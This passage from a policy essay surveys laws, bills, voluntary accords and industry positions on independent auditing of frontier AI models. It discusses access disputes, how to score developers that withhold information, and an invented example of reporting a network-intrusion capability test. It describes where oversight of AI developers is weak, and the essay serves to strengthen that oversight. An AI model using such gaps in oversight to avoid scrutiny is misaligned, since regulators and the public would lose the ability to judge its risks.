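Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2026.

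This power belongs to the Commission. METR or SecureBio could use it only if the Commission appointed them. Because it is a power to investigate, it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company tests a model before release.

The EU's code of practice covers routine testing. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The developer chooses the evaluator and has a good deal of freedom to decide what counts as "appropriate" access, which is why Charnock and colleagues tried to define three concrete levels.

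American states have required less. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that and still comply. New York's RAISE Act follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York at first passed an audit requirement as well, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

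Illinois kept its requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a law signed in July 2026 made the state the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits don't start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 10,000 times the larger penalty, so bad publicity will probably worry a developer more than the fine.

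The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. If the framework promises tests for biological risk before each release, an auditor might confirm that the tests took place without asking whether the test harness was any good. A developer can also make the audit easier to pass by promising less in its framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before the U.S. House, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go much further. Six members from both parties introduced it on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would create two kinds of audit, depending on the developer's size.

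The first is an annual check of whether a developer follows its own framework. This is much as in Illinois, except that a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the framework. The check would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results.

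The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. But the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These restrictions could damage a report, as the Hugging Face investigators found when they wrote part of theirs away from OpenAI's data.

The second kind applies to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. They would have to hire a verifier, an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Judging adequacy is harder and more useful than checking whether a company kept its promises. The assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

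Several details would fix problems that auditors have had under voluntary agreements:

- A verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before officials see it.
- The report must describe any important limit on the verifier's scope, access or information.
- If an attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Commerce official can read the original and rule on it.
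- A developer that withholds access can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A refusal that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

A verifier that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. METR has no comparable route at Anthropic.

The bill also has weaknesses. Licensing would keep out unqualified verifiers, but each developer could still look for the most lenient licensed one. The Gujarat experiment, which assigned auditors randomly, suggests that this choice matters. The bill does at least require an annual study of whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

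The standard verifiers would apply is also vague. Under it, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an attack that kills 50 people. There is no agreed method for doing this, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Under the bill, verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the threat of a lawsuit also makes auditors careful, and the bill would remove most of that incentive.

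The draft also contradicts itself on redactions. One clause gives officials a redacted copy of the annual compliance audit, while another requires developers to send the government an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Congress would need to settle this, because officials can't judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Other groups object that such a law could replace stronger state rules, as this bill would replace the Illinois audit. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government, and urged Congress to let states add their own rules.

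Senators were discussing a different approach that month. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government reviewers to test products, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report. Developers would then have no say in who tested them. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules, so the plan's chances looked poor.

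### The White House accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers a company should have under the accord: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them.

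The board committee is a sensible addition because it gives an auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work it has criticised. But the four layers leave open the main questions about the auditor: who appoints it, what it may see and whether the public ever reads its findings. A company could meet the third layer with a generous arrangement like METR's at Anthropic or with a much narrower one, and OpenAI has already presented its disputed pilot as fulfilling the accord.

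The accord creates no legal duties, but its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

The table shows how much of the choice each scheme leaves to the developer. A dash means no information.

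| Scheme | Status | Who examines the developer | What they can demand | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The Commission or its experts | Documents, the model, source code | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators | What signatories promised | The developer |
| California and New York | Law | No outside auditor required | Nothing | Nobody |
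| Illinois | Law; audits start in 2028 | An annual auditor | — | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee in September 2026 | An auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest developers | Necessary records, staff and systems | The developer |
| Senate talks | Under discussion in September 2026 | Government reviewers | Proof of reasonable steps; products to test | The commerce secretary |
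| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor | — | — |

### What evaluators and developers want

Evaluators responded to the September pledges with terms of their own. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation and to have funding that stays secure after an unflattering report.

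The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms for outside evaluations, as an example of conditions that evaluators could standardise. Its examples of early use include SecureBio, Transluce and METR's four-company report. The companies could still decide which non-public facts METR disclosed in that report, so adopting AEF-1 evidently doesn't end the developer's control over confidential material.

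The industry's position is more cautious. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what members do or have considered. They use outsiders to confirm the company's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. The developer decides when and how deeply to involve these outsiders, and gives them the minimum information necessary.

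| Issue | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Frontier Model Forum | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Never dependent on findings; funding secure after criticism | Calls for sustainable funding, without details | Compliance auditors' pay can't depend on results |
| Appointment | Several independent organisations per company | Developer decides when to engage assessors | Developer hires; verifiers need a licence |
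| Editorial control | Full control for the evaluator | No stated position | Verifier signs its report and sends it to the government |
| Redaction | Time-limited process, for listed reasons only | No stated position | Listed reasons only; an official can review cuts to verifiers' reports |
| Access | Like that of senior staff doing similar work | Minimum necessary | Everything reasonably necessary |

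The biggest disagreement is about access. A rule of minimum access works only if someone knows in advance what the audit will need, and the same is true of Bucknall and Trager's similar proposal. The Frontier Model Forum allows a company's own staff to carry out open-ended tests if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. Such tests may produce good research, but they aren't an outside assessment by the evaluators' standard.

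The letter's signatories want several independent evaluators but leave open who should pick them. A company could meet every condition on independence and still invite only the organisations it finds easiest to work with.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, ranging from a short audit of one system to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. If an audit report stated its level on the front, readers would know roughly how much dishonesty the auditor could have caught.

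There is a good case for a public body to set the rules on access, publication and redaction, because each developer benefits from terms that protect it from bad news. The developer can still run the security controls, since it knows its own systems best. Assigning auditors is harder, because few organisations can do this work at present and a government could favour friendly ones. Once there are enough licensed auditors, assigning them at random would reduce favouritism by both developers and governments.

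### When the developer refuses access

Until such rules exist, auditors will sometimes have to assess things they weren't allowed to see. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes the dilemma in a post on third-party risk assessment. If the auditor makes its best guess, a developer that is doing worse than the auditor would guess benefits from withholding information. If the auditor assumes the worst, developers have a reason to share more, but readers can't read the score as the auditor's best guess.

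AI Lab Watch, which graded AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the scorecard less credible. Staff who know that their company's security is better than its score are likely to dismiss the other scores too, including any that are right.

The dilemma is less severe if refusing access is informative. Suppose three developers have true risk scores of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, where 10 is the most dangerous, and the auditor knows the three scores but not which developer has which. If all three refuse access, the auditor's best guess for each is the average, 5. The safest developer can lower its score to 2 by opening its records. The best guess for the other two is then 6.5, so the developer with a true score of 5 opens its records too. The auditor can then correctly give the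 last developer an 8, without having exaggerated at any point.

This fails when developers refuse for other reasons. If the safest developer refuses in order to protect a trade secret, the auditor might give it an 8 and be badly wrong. Google may well have been in this position. Since auditors rarely know why a developer refused, they can't infer much from the refusal.

A better solution is to publish two judgements. The auditor could report that a developer's security is probably good, and separately that the developer supplied no evidence for it. The security judgement stays an honest estimate, and customers and regulators can respond to the lack of evidence by asking for it or refusing to rely on the model without it. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would give developers a reason to disclose more, so auditors wouldn't need to use the risk score as a punishment.

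A developer can also grant access but forbid the auditor to publish what it saw. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", though not as a criticism, for reading private material and publishing a conclusion without the facts behind it. This lets evidence that would otherwise stay inside the company inform a public judgement, but readers have to trust the auditor's reasoning as well as its honesty.

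### One finding, reported three ways

Companies have now promised outsiders much more access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure that the results are useful. An auditor with a company laptop and 10,000 internal documents still has to show which documents support its conclusion and whether missing ones could overturn it.

Take an invented example. An auditor tests whether an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network in nine steps. The model makes 200 attempts and never succeeds. In 30 of them it refuses to try. In another 40 it has finished six steps when it reaches its limit of 10 million tokens. The auditor could report this in one sentence:

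> The model was unable to break into the network.

Every word is true, but many readers will take it to mean that the model can't do this kind of hacking. A second version adds the terms of access:

> The model did not break into the network in 200 attempts. The auditor had eight working days, a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt and a version of the model that still refuses some requests. The developer reviewed the report for confidential information.

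This is much better, and an expert could work out what is wrong with the test. Most readers couldn't, because nothing in it connects the token limit or the refusals to the result. A third version makes the connection:

> The model tried to break into the network 170 times and never succeeded. In 40 of those attempts, it ran out of tokens after completing six of the nine steps, so a larger budget might have let it succeed. It refused in another 30 attempts. The auditor asked for ten times the budget and for a version without refusals, but the developer declined both requests. One success under either condition would have shown that the model could break in. The results apply only to this version at this budget.

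If the 170 genuine attempts were independent, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model's success rate under these conditions is below about 1.8%. The attempts provide very little evidence about its success rate with a budget of 100 million tokens, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking test. An official might approve the model after reading the first version, but would probably ask the developer to run one more test after reading the third.

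The third version follows the principle behind an accountant's qualified opinion, which has to state what the missing evidence might have changed. If a developer objects that this is speculation, the auditor can point out that the model was two-thirds of the way through a task when it ran out of tokens. The auditor should also leave out remote possibilities, since a list of 50 limits would bury the two that matter. It also helps to write down which results would change the conclusion before testing starts, when nobody has a result to defend.

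Staufer and colleagues proposed a standard format for much of this in *Audit Cards* (2025). A card would cover six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the auditors' level of access to the model, and a standard card would make such omissions easy to notice.

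A card that only described the auditor's access would resemble the second version of the hacking report. To get the third version, auditors could also state, for each main finding, which missing evidence would be most likely to reverse it and whether they asked for that evidence. They would need a contract that lets them disclose refused requests, as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does.
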